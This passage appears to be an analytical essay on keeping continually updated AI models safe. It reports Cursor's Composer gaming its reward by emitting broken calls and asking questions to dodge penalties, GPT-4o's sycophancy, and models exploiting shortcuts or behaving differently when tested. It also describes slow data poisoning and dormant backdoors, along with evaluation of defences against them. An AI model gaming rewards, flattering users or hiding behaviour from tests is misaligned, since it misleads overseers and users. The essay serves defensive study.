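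where $\pi(a\mid s,\theta)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the reward, and $J$ is the average reward that training tries to raise. An example with a reward of zero adds nothing to this average, and neither does a discarded one.

Jackson and colleagues found that Composer was producing broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. Suppose completing a task earns 1 and failing earns −1. On a task that Composer completes 20 per cent of the time, a valid attempt earns $0.2-0.8=-0.6$ on average, whereas a broken call is not penalised. Training therefore makes valid attempts at such tasks less likely. Because the probabilities of all actions must add up to one, broken calls become more likely even though nothing rewards them directly. The team fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the training data as negative examples.

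A security filter could cause the same problem. If the appliance shop discards every conversation that looks like fraud, its assistant never receives a negative reward for being too lenient in those conversations. The shop would do better to keep some of them and have its own staff check the decisions.

The other fault was that Composer could avoid any penalty for bad code by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. This was harder to correct because, unlike a broken tool call, a question is sometimes the right response to an ambiguous request. Penalizing every question would have encouraged Composer to edit code without knowing what the user wanted.

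With the simple rewards above, Composer would stop shifting towards questions once it was making only the edits that had a better than even chance of success. Jackson and colleagues write that with Composer's actual reward function, the incentive never reversed because of a quirk, which they do not explain, and that editing rates would have fallen sharply if nobody had intervened. They noticed the problem by monitoring the percentage of edits over time, and changed the reward function to stabilise that percentage.

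At Cursor's pace of about 34 releases a week, small declines would add up quickly. If each release cut the editing rate by 1 per cent of its current value, the rate would fall by nearly 30 per cent in a week. A test that compared each version with the one before would have to detect a 1 per cent change, but the decline would be obvious on a chart of the whole week.

Some affected versions almost certainly passed the gate, since the model could learn this habit from live sessions only if a version that already had some of it was deployed. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes CursorBench, the one evaluation that Jackson and colleagues name, as a set of tasks from the company's own coding sessions. A typical task requires changing 181 lines of code, so a model that mostly asked questions should score badly. Perhaps the drop in score between consecutive versions was too small to count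 as significant, or the habit appeared mainly with real users. Cassano said the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in each, which would limit what any simulated test can show.

Monitoring worked here because the change affected a simple total across all users. A narrower change, such as recommending one insecure software package to the few people who ask about a particular task, would barely affect that total.

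### What Cursor has not disclosed

Cursor has published much more about how it trains Composer than about how it decides whether an update passes its gate. Jackson and colleagues do not define a significant regression, so it is unclear how large a loss the gate allows. They worry that a candidate may be "worse than the previous one", which suggests that Cursor compares each candidate with its predecessor, but they do not say whether it also tests candidates against a frozen version. Doing so would take little extra work and would help guard against gradual losses that comparisons between consecutive versions miss.

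Cursor also regularly replaces CursorBench tasks to match what developers now ask for, and by the third edition the typical task had more than doubled in size. This keeps the benchmark relevant, but scores from different editions are not directly comparable. To measure drift over a year, Cursor would have to run the old model on the new tasks or keep using some of the old tasks.

Jackson and colleagues do not mention safety evaluations in their description of the release cycle. For a coding assistant, these might test whether a candidate writes insecure code, runs destructive commands or helps attack someone else's computer. *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists tests of code quality and how the model handles ambiguous prompts, but it covers the development of a whole model and does not specify which tests Cursor repeats every five hours.

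The account also doesn't cover malicious users. Its argument that live training exposes reward faults relies on "real users trying to get things done", which describes most of Cursor's customers but not someone trying to manipulate the model. Cursor may limit each user account's influence or filter suspicious sessions, and would have good reason not to publish the details. Cassano declined to discuss the reward signal. Secrecy makes manipulation harder, although the A/B results give some idea of what Cursor values.

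Quarantining new data is a standard defence, but it conflicts with Cursor's frequent updates. Kloft and Laskov suggested holding data for perhaps 24 hours. By then Cursor could have released four or five newer versions, and the quarantined sessions would come from a model no longer in use. A developer could quarantine the candidate model instead of the data, but this would also lengthen the update cycle. Cassano expects the cycle to become longer anyway as the model takes on longer tasks, which might leave more time for checks.

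Cursor's signals probably do limit an adversary's share of the training data. The shop in the earlier example trained only on the few conversations with votes, which gave an adversary who always voted a large share of the data. In a large share of sessions, including those of users who never rate anything, Cursor can observe whether an edit stays in the code, so an adversary's share of the data should be closer to their share of actual use. This helps less with unusual topics, where there may be few honest sessions to outweigh the false ones.

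It isn't clear how central live training has remained, because Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which describes a later model, does not mention it. The later model found its own shortcuts in simulated tasks. In one, it had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had deleted from a program, and it recovered part of the missing code from a leftover cache file. Cursor found these shortcuts with AI monitoring tools, so it was evidently checking more than the test scores.

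### Why OpenAI released a flattering model

Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to exploit a reward fault with real users than in a simulation, where cheating just raises the score. That seems right for broken tool calls, which annoy users, but less convincing for faults that users like, such as the one in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

The update combined several candidate improvements, including changes to how the model used feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI tests such changes separately, then combines them and evaluates the resulting model. It later suspected that combining these changes had caused the sycophancy. Sanderson and colleagues found a similar effect with poison in two training stages.

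User ratings mattered because they changed the balance between reward signals. A made-up example shows how this could happen without dishonest ratings or any change in how each signal scores the answers. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight and user approval has the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If the main signal's weight drops to 60 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

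OpenAI's explanation for GPT‑4o's sycophancy remains tentative. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer review published later, it added the interaction between changes as a cause, but called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. It also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, without evidence that it did so in general. Ratings probably contributed, but outsiders can't tell how much.

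The update did well on offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, general usefulness and personality. It had presumably passed the safety evaluations too, since OpenAI runs those before its A/B tests. But the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mainly to track progress. None of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy, so the update could pass them all despite this fault.

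The A/B tests were not fully independent of the training, because they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably do well on such a test. High ratings in the test show that training achieved its target, but a developer needs other evidence that the target was right.

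The expert testers came closest to finding the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during testing. Some testers worried more about changes in tone and style, and OpenAI gave their concerns less weight than the favourable user data.

Late on the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. This reduced the harm before the rollback began the next day. Editing the prompt is much faster than replacing a model used by 500 million people a week, but it leaves the weights unchanged.

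OpenAI then said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers test a model before general release. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to explain even small updates in future.

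This was a failure of the evaluation gate rather than slow poisoning. OpenAI's account mentions no coordinated voting, and the change arrived in one release that was bad enough for staff to recognise the problem within days. If the gate had included a test for sycophancy, comparing the release with the previous one would probably have caught the problem.

### A habit that grew over several releases

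A better example of slow drift came from OpenAI a few months later, though the fault was much less serious. Its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model had become oddly familiar. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increase did not look alarming, but it was larger with GPT-5.4, and staff looked for the cause.

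OpenAI traced the goblin mentions to an optional personality called Nerdy, which it had trained with a reward for playful language. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same problem that did not. Nerdy produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions. These figures imply that goblin mentions were about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

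The habit of mentioning goblins also spread to responses that did not use the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks later training then reinforced the habit, because it reused some of the model's own rewarded answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, as examples for the next model.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but it had already begun training GPT-5.5. That model never offered Nerdy, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI found many examples containing creature words in GPT-5.5's training data and added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress those words.

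This is evidence from production that a small effect can survive several releases and outlast its original source, but it does not show how often a harmful behaviour would do so. OpenAI wrote the faulty reward, so the habit did not come from users' votes, and a few extra mentions of goblins would be no reason to block a release on safety grounds. Still, slow poisoning poses a similar detection problem. In this case no evaluation score collapsed. The investigation started with complaints, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked colleagues to count them. A gradual preference for one repair firm would be harder to spot, because there would be no odd word to count.

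OpenAI is not the only developer to reuse answers from earlier models. Cursor writes that Grok 4.5 regenerated examples used to fine-tune its successor, Grok 4.6, and that model-based checks filtered out problematic ones. Such checks may catch obvious faults, but a checking model could easily miss a bias it shares with the model that wrote the examples. A developer who removes poisoned feedback should therefore also look for answers in the training data that came from an affected model.

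### Tay and other systems that reacted in public

Before these cases, the usual example of users corrupting an AI system was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Within hours, Tay was repeating offensive remarks and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users. As Neowin reported, users could tell Tay to repeat what they had said, so some of the worst posts required no learning. Microsoft took Tay offline and apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016).

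Tay shows that some people will attack a public chatbot for amusement. It provides little evidence about slow poisoning, because the attack was fast and visible, and there was no release gate between what users wrote and what Tay posted. A patient adversary would try to avoid the attention that got Tay shut down so quickly.

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok made antisemitic remarks on X, including praise for Hitler. CBS News quoted Elon Musk as saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which describes manipulation within a conversation, not poisoned training data. In the same report, xAI said that users on X helped it identify where to improve the model's training. Staff could have done this by reading complaints and choosing new training data themselves, so the statement does not establish that users' reactions changed the weights automatically.

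Musk later announced a faster process, in which Grok 4.2 would improve every week through real-world use and user feedback, according to Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog. That would be close to the shop's weekly cycle, but a second-hand report of a product announcement is weak evidence of how xAI trains its models. Cursor remains the much better documented case. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), by the reinforcement-learning project RLinf, called Cursor's Tab the first successful use of online reinforcement learning to improve a production service.

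### Why a slow attack might never become public

None of these accounts from Cursor, OpenAI and Microsoft describes an adversary who slowly poisoned a gated production model. How reassuring this is depends on how likely such an attack would have been to become public. Suppose someone starts with a 20 per cent belief that at least one has happened. Hearing of none should lower that belief to about 5 per cent if the public would hear of an attack 80 per cent of the time, but only to about 18 per cent if the public would hear of it 10 per cent of the time.

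The chance is probably low, because a successful slow attack passes the developer's tests by definition and so produces no failed evaluation to investigate. Companies can only describe the faults they found. Cursor noticed a change in a rate it was already tracking, and OpenAI noticed sycophancy because the change was sudden and hundreds of millions of people were using the model. We can't infer from these cases how many smaller or narrower changes went unnoticed.

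Finding a change is also easier than explaining it. OpenAI needed about four months to trace the cause of the goblins, even though it had full access to its training data and rewards and nobody was trying to hide the cause. With poisoned feedback, the developer would have to distinguish a group of malicious accounts from customers who happened to share a preference. By the time anyone looked, the developer might have deleted the old sessions or mixed them with answers from several later models.

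A developer that found an attack might keep it private, because publishing the details could embarrass the company, expose customers' data or help the next attacker. OpenAI and Cursor have described their own mistakes, but those were accidents they had already corrected. An unresolved attack by a customer would be much harder to write about.

The lack of reports may also reflect a lack of attempts. Frequent training on live use is fairly new, so until recently there were few production systems on which to try slow poisoning. Jain wrote in September 2025 that most providers of language models still released new versions only every few months. Slow poisoning also makes more sense for an adversary who wants a lasting change that affects other people's conversations. Someone who wants a fraudulent refund this week can try to trick the assistant directly, without spending months on its training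 data.

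## Gate designs meant to catch accumulated change

Comparing candidates with a fixed reference and keeping an error budget both help against gradual losses on a measured score, but not against backdoors or changes in behaviour that no test measures. Researchers have also tried limiting how far an update may move the model, intervening during training, and controlling the training data.

### Limits on each edit

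The simplest limit applies to one update at a time. Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, tested such limits on a language model that learns new facts through a series of edits. Each edit trains an adapter. Before merging it into the model, a program tests the model on questions from earlier edits and measures the damage as the drop in accuracy, the loss of confidence (how much less probability the new version gives to its own answers than the old version gave to its own), or the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new versions' predictions, in bits per token.

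If the damage $f$ exceeds a budget $\epsilon$, the program shrinks the adapter's weights $W$. It looks for the largest factor $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1 that satisfies

$$f(\alpha W)\le\epsilon,$$

and rejects the edit if there isn't one.

Hoy and Celik made eight edits in a row to the model Qwen2.5-7B and repeated this 12 times for each setting. When each version could diverge from the previous one by at most 0.5 bits, the final model differed from the original by an average of 1.46 bits, nearly three times the limit, which is bio-creep after just eight edits. The measured changes averaged about 0.33 bits per edit, and seven of them add up to 2.3 bits, so the edits may have partly cancelled each other, though this comparison is rough because divergences don't add up exactly. A slow poisoner's edits would all push in the same direction and would probably cancel less.

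Shrinking an edit instead of rejecting it may also help an adversary. If a poisoned edit is too large to pass, the gate reduces it to the largest size that will. With a 7 per cent limit on lost accuracy, the gate shrank 41 of the 84 edits it checked and rejected none. A developer worried about poisoning should at least examine the data behind any edit that exceeds the limit.

The choice of measure affected accuracy on the edited facts even when the total drift was similar. With the 7 per cent accuracy limit, the final divergence was 1.39 bits and accuracy averaged five percentage points higher than the original model's. With the 0.5-bit divergence limit, it averaged about 2.5 points lower than the original's. Both averages are uncertain, because the standard errors at individual steps were mostly 4 to 10 points. Still, they illustrate that the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it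 is good.

Hoy and Celik do not report results for the same edits without a gate, so it is hard to say how much forgetting the gates prevented. Their tests also had no adversary. The confidence measure would miss a model that had become equally sure of a false answer, and none of the measures would reliably detect a change unrelated to the earlier questions. Metales and Grabenheinrich found the same weakness in their regression test. Checking an edit can take up to five extra evaluations.

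Eight edits is also a short sequence. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tested a different method, StableEdit, on 500,000 edits in batches of 100, or 5,000 updates. The paper measured whether the edits worked and left other facts unchanged, but it did not test whether the model still refused harmful requests. Researchers could therefore test drift limits over far longer sequences than Hoy and Celik did, and add safety evaluations.

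### Certified regions of weights

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes how to certify a region of weights in advance. Every model in the region meets a stated requirement, so the developer can train on any data without retesting that requirement, as long as the weights stay inside the region.

In the simplest case, the region is a box that gives each weight a lowest and a highest allowed value. Suppose a tiny model declines a refund claim whenever $2w_1-w_2$ is positive. If the box allows $w_1$ between 0.8 and 1.2 and $w_2$ between 0.5 and 1.5, the lowest possible result is

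$$2\times0.8-1.5=0.1,$$

so every model in the box declines the claim. If the next round of training proposes $w_1=0.7$, the program moves it back to 0.8.

For a neural network, the program carries these ranges through each layer to find the worst possible output on each test example. It then looks for a large box $T$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar\phi(T,x_i,y_i)\le\delta.$$

Here $\bar\phi$ is an upper limit on the error that any model in the box could make on example $x_i$ with correct answer $y_i$, and $\delta$ is the highest average error the developer will accept. The box needs to be large because a box containing only the current model would be safe but prevent any learning.

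The developer must also allow for the chance that the test examples are unrepresentative. With 1,000 independent examples and 95 per cent confidence, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality requires a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2\times1000}}\approx0.039.$$

The worst model in the box must score about 94 per cent on the test examples to guarantee 90 per cent accuracy on future cases of the same kind.

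This design prevents losses on the certified score from accumulating. Unlike the other designs here, it guarantees this no matter how many updates the developer makes, even if an adversary chooses all the training data.

But the guarantee covers only the property in the formula. Suppose the shop certifies that its assistant will decline at least 90 per cent of invalid refund claims. The assistant could still start recommending one repair firm to everyone, because the formula doesn't cover recommendations. It could also approve every claim that contains an odd phrase, if such claims are too rare to bring the rate below 90 per cent, or make all its permitted mistakes on the most expensive claims. The shop could certify more properties, but someone would have to think of each one and express it as a score that a program can calculate, which is fairly easy for refund decisions but much harder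 for flattery.

The certified models were also small. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a network with two small convolutional layers and one final layer to recognise handwritten digits, two digits at a time. After the first pair, training inside the basic box reached only 20 per cent accuracy on the second pair. Using some data from the second task to decide which weights needed room to change raised this to 73 per cent, though results varied considerably between runs. This approach requires knowing what a future update will need to teach, and developers rarely know that. In a separate comparison, training on two tasks took 43 seconds with the certified method and 16 seconds with ordinary training.

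In the experiments with larger models, the guarantee covered only changes to a small classifier that used the larger model's output. For example, the researchers trained a single layer to recognise hate speech from frozen language models' numerical representations of text. Extending the guarantee to a whole language model would be difficult because the calculated ranges become looser as the network gets deeper, until the early layers have almost no room to change.

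With several requirements, the developer can calculate a box for each and keep the weights within the region where all the boxes overlap. That region can only shrink as requirements accumulate. If the developer has kept examples from earlier tasks, they can instead calculate a new box around the current weights. This is safe as long as the requirement is a fixed score, but if the requirement were "no more than one point below the current version", recalculating the box every week would bring back bio-creep.

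The shop could plausibly use a small certified classifier to approve or decline refunds, while a frozen language model handled the conversation.

### A reference made from the released model's own answers

*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (Lee, Patil and colleagues, 2026) studies an adversary who supplies the starting model instead of the feedback. The model is designed to behave safely when released but become harmful after someone fine-tunes it on ordinary data. The attack exploits the same gap in testing as Pang and colleagues' attack on an image classifier.

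The defence relies on the adversary's need to keep the released model looking safe. Before fine-tuning, the developer gives that model 50 harmful requests and saves its responses. The model also rewrites each request to remove the harmful intent. For example, a request to install software from an untrusted link might become a request to open the official download page.

The program checks every training step by first making a trial step. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ measure how unlikely a model with weights $\theta$ is to give saved response $i$ to the harmful request, and let $\tilde\ell_i(\theta)$ measure the same for the harmless version. If $\theta_0$ are the released model's weights and $\theta'$ are the weights after the trial step, the program adds the penalty

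$$\frac{\mu}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\max\{0,\ell_i(\theta')-\ell_i(\theta_0)\}+\max\{0,\tilde\ell_i(\theta_0)-\tilde\ell_i(\theta')\}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of saved examples and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The part with $\ell_i$ becomes positive when the safe response to a harmful request becomes less likely than it was at release. The part with $\tilde\ell_i$ becomes positive when that response becomes more likely for a harmless request, a sign of growing overcaution. Otherwise training continues without a penalty. The method guides training and does not block a release, so a developer would still need a gate afterwards.

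The table shows how often Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, gave harmful answers to 200 test requests. The ordinary fine-tuning used school mathematics problems.

| Attack on the released model | At release | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the defence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dormant harmfulness | 0% | 61.5% | 1% |
| Backdoor with a trigger | 61.5% | 74.5% | 0% |
| Training that weakened refusals | 61% | 61% | 12% |

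Simply mixing the saved examples into the training data also prevented harmful answers in the dormant case, but the model then refused 44 per cent of harmless test requests, compared with 2 per cent with the trial-step penalty. On agents that take actions such as sending email, the defence reduced average rates of harmful actions from as high as 93.9 per cent to at most 14.2 per cent. It took about 3.2 seconds per training step, compared with 2.7 to 3 seconds for the other defences. The largest models in these tests had 8 billion parameters.

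### When the reference is already compromised

In the lower two rows of the table, a harmful released model still seems to provide a good reference, but with help from Lee and colleagues. When a language model rarely refused, they explicitly asked it to write a refusal and saved that. This requires someone to know in advance that the request is harmful and should be refused. If the shop saved its assistant's refund decisions after months of drift, the saved decisions would include that drift.

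The researchers also replaced saved responses with harmful ones. When they replaced up to three-quarters of the responses, a poisoned language agent still took harmful actions in less than 10 per cent of tests, but the rate rose to about 99 per cent when they replaced all of them. An agent that works from screenshots was more sensitive, and its rate of harmful actions rose from 6 to 49 per cent when they replaced half the responses.

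Responses from an older, clean version of the model can work worse than the poisoned model's own. In the attack that weakened refusals, the rate of harmful answers was 54.5 per cent when the clean version wrote the refusals, compared with 12 per cent when the poisoned model wrote them. The penalty applied only if a refusal became less likely than it already was under the poisoned model, which was already very unlikely to produce the clean version's wording. Comparing the two versions' refusal rates directly would avoid this problem.

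Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned the dormant model on mathematics, then medical questions, then code. They compared keeping the original saved responses with making a new set before each stage.

| Harmful answers after each stage | Mathematics | Medicine | Code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | 61.5% | 64.5% | 73% |
| Original responses kept | 1% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Responses renewed at each stage | 1% | 0% | 4.5% |

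Renewing the responses makes the reference move, so a higher final rate is expected, but the difference was only nine harmful answers against three, out of 200. Three stages are too few to tell whether the difference would grow. The training data was also clean at every stage, whereas a slow poisoner would add more poison before each renewal. I expect the fixed set to be safer over fifty updates, though someone would need to revise it when the correct responses changed.

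The saved requests limit what the defence can detect. The defence generalised to some kinds of harmful action that the adversary had not used in the poisoning, but 50 requests about crime and fraud would probably not prevent a growing preference for one repair firm.

### How far researchers have tested the Oxford proposals

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's post suggests five ways to deal with models that keep changing, but acknowledges that none is fully developed. One is a limit on total drift, which would trigger a new evaluation when a model moved too far from the version evaluators tested. *SafeAnchor* includes a working example, which sets the limit at 5 per cent below the original refusal rate.

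*SafeAnchor* is also designed to prevent the drift. It uses 500 examples to estimate which directions of change in the adapter's weights most affect safe behaviour, then reduces or removes movement in those directions during training. Ordinary training on medicine, law and code cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score, which combines refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias, from 91.4 to 43.6. With *SafeAnchor*, the score fell only to 85.2, and performance on the new subjects was about one point lower than with ordinary training. Mixing safety examples into 10 per cent of the training data gave a safety score of 64.8. These results support combining a drift limit with protection during training.

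Another proposal is to separate the stable parts of a model, which would contain its safety behaviour, from the parts that learn. This would be easier if safety occupied an identifiable set of weights. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, used four existing methods to look for such sets, repeating each search with ten collections of harmful requests. They could not reproduce the published results for the method that identifies whole layers. For the others, they measured the overlap between the ten sets $S_0,\ldots,S_9$ as

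$$\frac{|S_0\cap S_1\cap\cdots\cap S_9|}{|S_0\cup S_1\cup\cdots\cup S_9|}.$$

The overlap is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Most results were between 0.28 and 0.72. For one method applied to Llama-2-7B-Chat, the overlap fell from 0.62 to 0.16 after the researchers removed weights that also mattered for harmless requests.

The measure is strict, because a weight found in nine of the ten searches still counts as a disagreement. Randomly chosen sets would have almost no overlap, so the methods are finding something real. But the results suggest that a developer can't simply locate the safety weights, freeze them and let everything else learn. *SafeAnchor*'s success doesn't contradict this, because protecting an approximate set of directions may prevent much ordinary forgetting and still leave gaps for an adversary.

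A developer can instead build the separation in from the start, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did by training a small classifier on a frozen model. Freezing a chatbot's original weights and training an adapter protects less, because the adapter can still override the original model's refusals.

The post proposes checking the model's internal mechanisms, in the hope that researchers could identify, say, 50 features that produce refusals and check them after every batch of training. This might take fewer resources than testing thousands of prompts and reveal damage before the model's answers changed. According to the post, the tools for following such features through training do not exist yet.

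Goel (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, tested a related idea on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. During fine-tuning, a predictor estimated the risk of harm from the model's internal activity before it answered, and the training program restricted updates based on that estimate. According to Goel, this preserved safety under both harmless and adversarial fine-tuning. However, recognising harmful intent does not confirm that the mechanism for refusing it has survived. Even a perfect check of that mechanism would not detect that the model favours a repair firm, because recommending a firm involves no refusal.

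Continuous certification would replace a single approval with ongoing monitoring that regulators could see in real time. People would notice a measured loss sooner, but regulators would have to keep up with developers who update their models several times a day.

Detailed update logs would help the developer find out which updates caused a change and which old version is safe to restore, but they would not prevent a bad release.

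| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Limit on total drift | *SafeAnchor* tested one over three harmless adaptations |
| Separate stable and changing parts | Works for small classifiers on frozen models; Li and colleagues found that methods for locating safety weights disagree |
| Checks on internal mechanisms | Goel tested a risk predictor during fine-tuning |
| Continuous certification | No experimental test against slow poisoning |
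| Update logs | No experimental test against slow poisoning |

### Controlling the data and the starting point

Tests of a finished model can find only the behaviours that someone thought to test for. Data provenance, caps on each user's influence and retraining from a clean checkpoint limit what goes into the model, so they can offer some protection even when nobody knows what the adversary wants.

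Data provenance means recording where each training example came from. The shop would record the account that cast the vote, the date, and the version of the assistant that wrote the answer. If it later finds a group of fraudulent accounts, it can identify every example they supplied and every release trained on those examples. Deleting the examples does not remove their effect from the current weights, so the shop would still have to retrain from a version that predates them, leaving out any answers that affected versions wrote. Provenance records can't be used to determine whether an honest-looking account is honest, and keeping detailed records of customers reduces their privacy.

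Capping each account's influence limits how much poison an adversary can supply. Suppose the shop collects 2,000 votes a week, 1,500 from 1,200 honest customers and 500 from 50 malicious accounts. The adversary supplies 25 per cent of the data. If the shop uses only one vote per account, it has 1,200 honest votes and 50 malicious ones, so the adversary's share falls to 4 per cent.

The cap works even if the shop doesn't know whether the malicious votes concern refunds, repair firms or a secret phrase. But if the adversary opens 500 accounts, their share rises to about 29 per cent. To defend against backdoors, the shop would also have to limit each account's total contribution and the number of examples on any narrow topic. These limits would discard some useful feedback, especially from the most active customers.

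Retraining from a clean checkpoint means starting each candidate from the same trusted old version instead of the latest release. In the refund example, poisoned feedback lowered the assistant's score by 0.8 points a week, or 16 points after twenty weeks. If the shop always started from the original assistant and trained only on the latest four weeks of data, older poisoned feedback would no longer affect the model, and the loss would stay at about 3.2 points, assuming the weekly effects add together.

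The shop would also lose useful lessons from older data and would have to train on four weeks of feedback every week. A clean start is less effective if the current model helps choose or write the new training data, as Rubinstein and colleagues' network detector did.

The checkpoint must also actually be free of poison. A version saved before the shop began using customer feedback can't contain poison from that feedback, so its date is better evidence than a good test score. But if the shop downloaded the original model, someone could have poisoned it before then, and Lee and colleagues' experiments show that such a model can look safe until it is first fine-tuned.

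### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed its approach to updates considerably since the 2019 proposal that Feng and colleagues studied. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how the maker of an AI-based medical device can seek approval for future changes in advance. According to the agency's 2024 Federal Register notice announcing an earlier version of the guidance, the plan should describe the intended modifications and the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and assess their impact. According to the National Law Review, an approved plan can authorise both the device and its planned modifications, so the manufacturer may not need to apply separately for each change.

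The guidance addresses cumulative change in the impact assessment. It recommends comparing the device with each modification against the unmodified version, and considering the combined effect of all planned modifications. Using this fixed reference should help against bio-creep. But the manufacturer writes the assessment before making the changes, so it can't replace testing the resulting versions, and a slow poisoner's changes would not appear in any plan. The guidance is also only advice; the law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that its "guidance documents do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".

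The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The Act sets no numerical limit on total drift, so how far a system can drift without a new assessment depends largely on how precisely the provider describes the permitted changes. An assessor could check a minimum refusal rate on a frozen test set, but "The assistant will adapt to customer feedback" would permit almost any change.

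Article 15 deals more directly with learning from users. Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must address such feedback loops with suitable measures. They must also take measures against data poisoning where appropriate. The article does not prescribe a particular gate, cap or retraining schedule. The shop's assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so these requirements would not apply to it.
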